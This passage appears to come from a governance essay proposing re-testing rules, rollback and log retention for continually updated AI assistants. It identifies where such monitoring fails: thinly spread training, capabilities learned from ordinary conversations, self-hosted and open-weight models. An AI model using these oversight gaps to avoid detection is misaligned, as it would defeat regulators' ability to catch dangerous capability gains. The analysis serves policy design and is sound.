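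In the second stage, the provider tests the whole system, using its current notes and tools and at least as much inference as any customer can obtain. It also gives the first approved version the same new questions. If the gain over that version on any listed dangerous skill could exceed the permitted amount, allowing for the margin of error, the provider must restore the last version that passed, including its weights, notes and scaffold. Passing a test resets the counts to zero, but later tests still compare the system with the first approved version.

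| What happens | What triggers the test | When |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | Time | Day 30 |
| An extra training run the size of *s1* | Extra training | During the third of its five passes |
| The same run, spread thinly at 0.8 million extra tokens a night | Extra training | Night 13 |
| The assistant saves a 400-byte program | Change of kind | The same day |
| Answers become ten times longer | Inference | Within days |
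| Security researchers discuss their work with the assistant | Time | Up to 30 days later |

The cumulative count catches the run in the third row, where no single night looks unusual. The last row is the weak point because those conversations arrive through the approved routine in ordinary amounts. Only the scheduled test can reveal what the assistant learned from them, and only if it covers hacking. If the change happens at a random time in the month, the average wait for the next test is 15 days, during which the assistant handles about 37,500 conversations. The provider could avoid this by serving only the last version that passed, but customers would get every improvement up to a month late.

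The rule requires at least 12 tests a year, compared with 365 if the provider tested every night's update. An operator that often changes its tools would need more tests. It might save the changes for the monthly test, which would do no harm.

### Who keeps the logs

The internet provider would have to keep most of the records: the training settings, a copy of each night's data, every version of the notes and scaffold, and the weights that passed each test. If it rents computing power or calls another company's model, that company can supply an independent token count. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record the tokens each request uses because they bill for them.

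Current retention periods are too short for this purpose. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90, according to Ansari. OpenAI's oldest records would therefore expire just as the test was due. The regulator could require companies to keep the counts for a year without the conversation text, which would be enough to check the totals and would protect customers' privacy.

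If the provider trains and runs the assistant on its own chips, no outside company holds a second set of figures. Ansari's mechanisms generally assume an operator that follows the rules, and none of the 20 gives adequate protection against a government that runs models on its own hardware. The internet provider is easier to deal with, because the threat of a fine can influence a company that has a name, an office, customers who may complain and employees who may report a false log.

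None of this applies to a person who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home. The assistant's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Training a low-rank adapter on as many tokens as *s1* used would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which such a card could do in a few hours. That person has no approved routine to exceed, and no company sees the tokens. A law could require logs, but the authorities would have no way to know if the logs were missing. Ansari notes that this kind of use has no shared monitoring, and Goemans and colleagues find that rules for organisations do little about open weights.

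The last point of control is the release of the weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, to allow for capabilities that others may add later. Before releasing open weights, a developer would test the model after some fine-tuning, with good tools and plenty of inference, and withhold the weights if it came too close to that level. Once the weights are public, the remaining protections are outside the AI system, such as the screening of orders by companies that make synthetic DNA.
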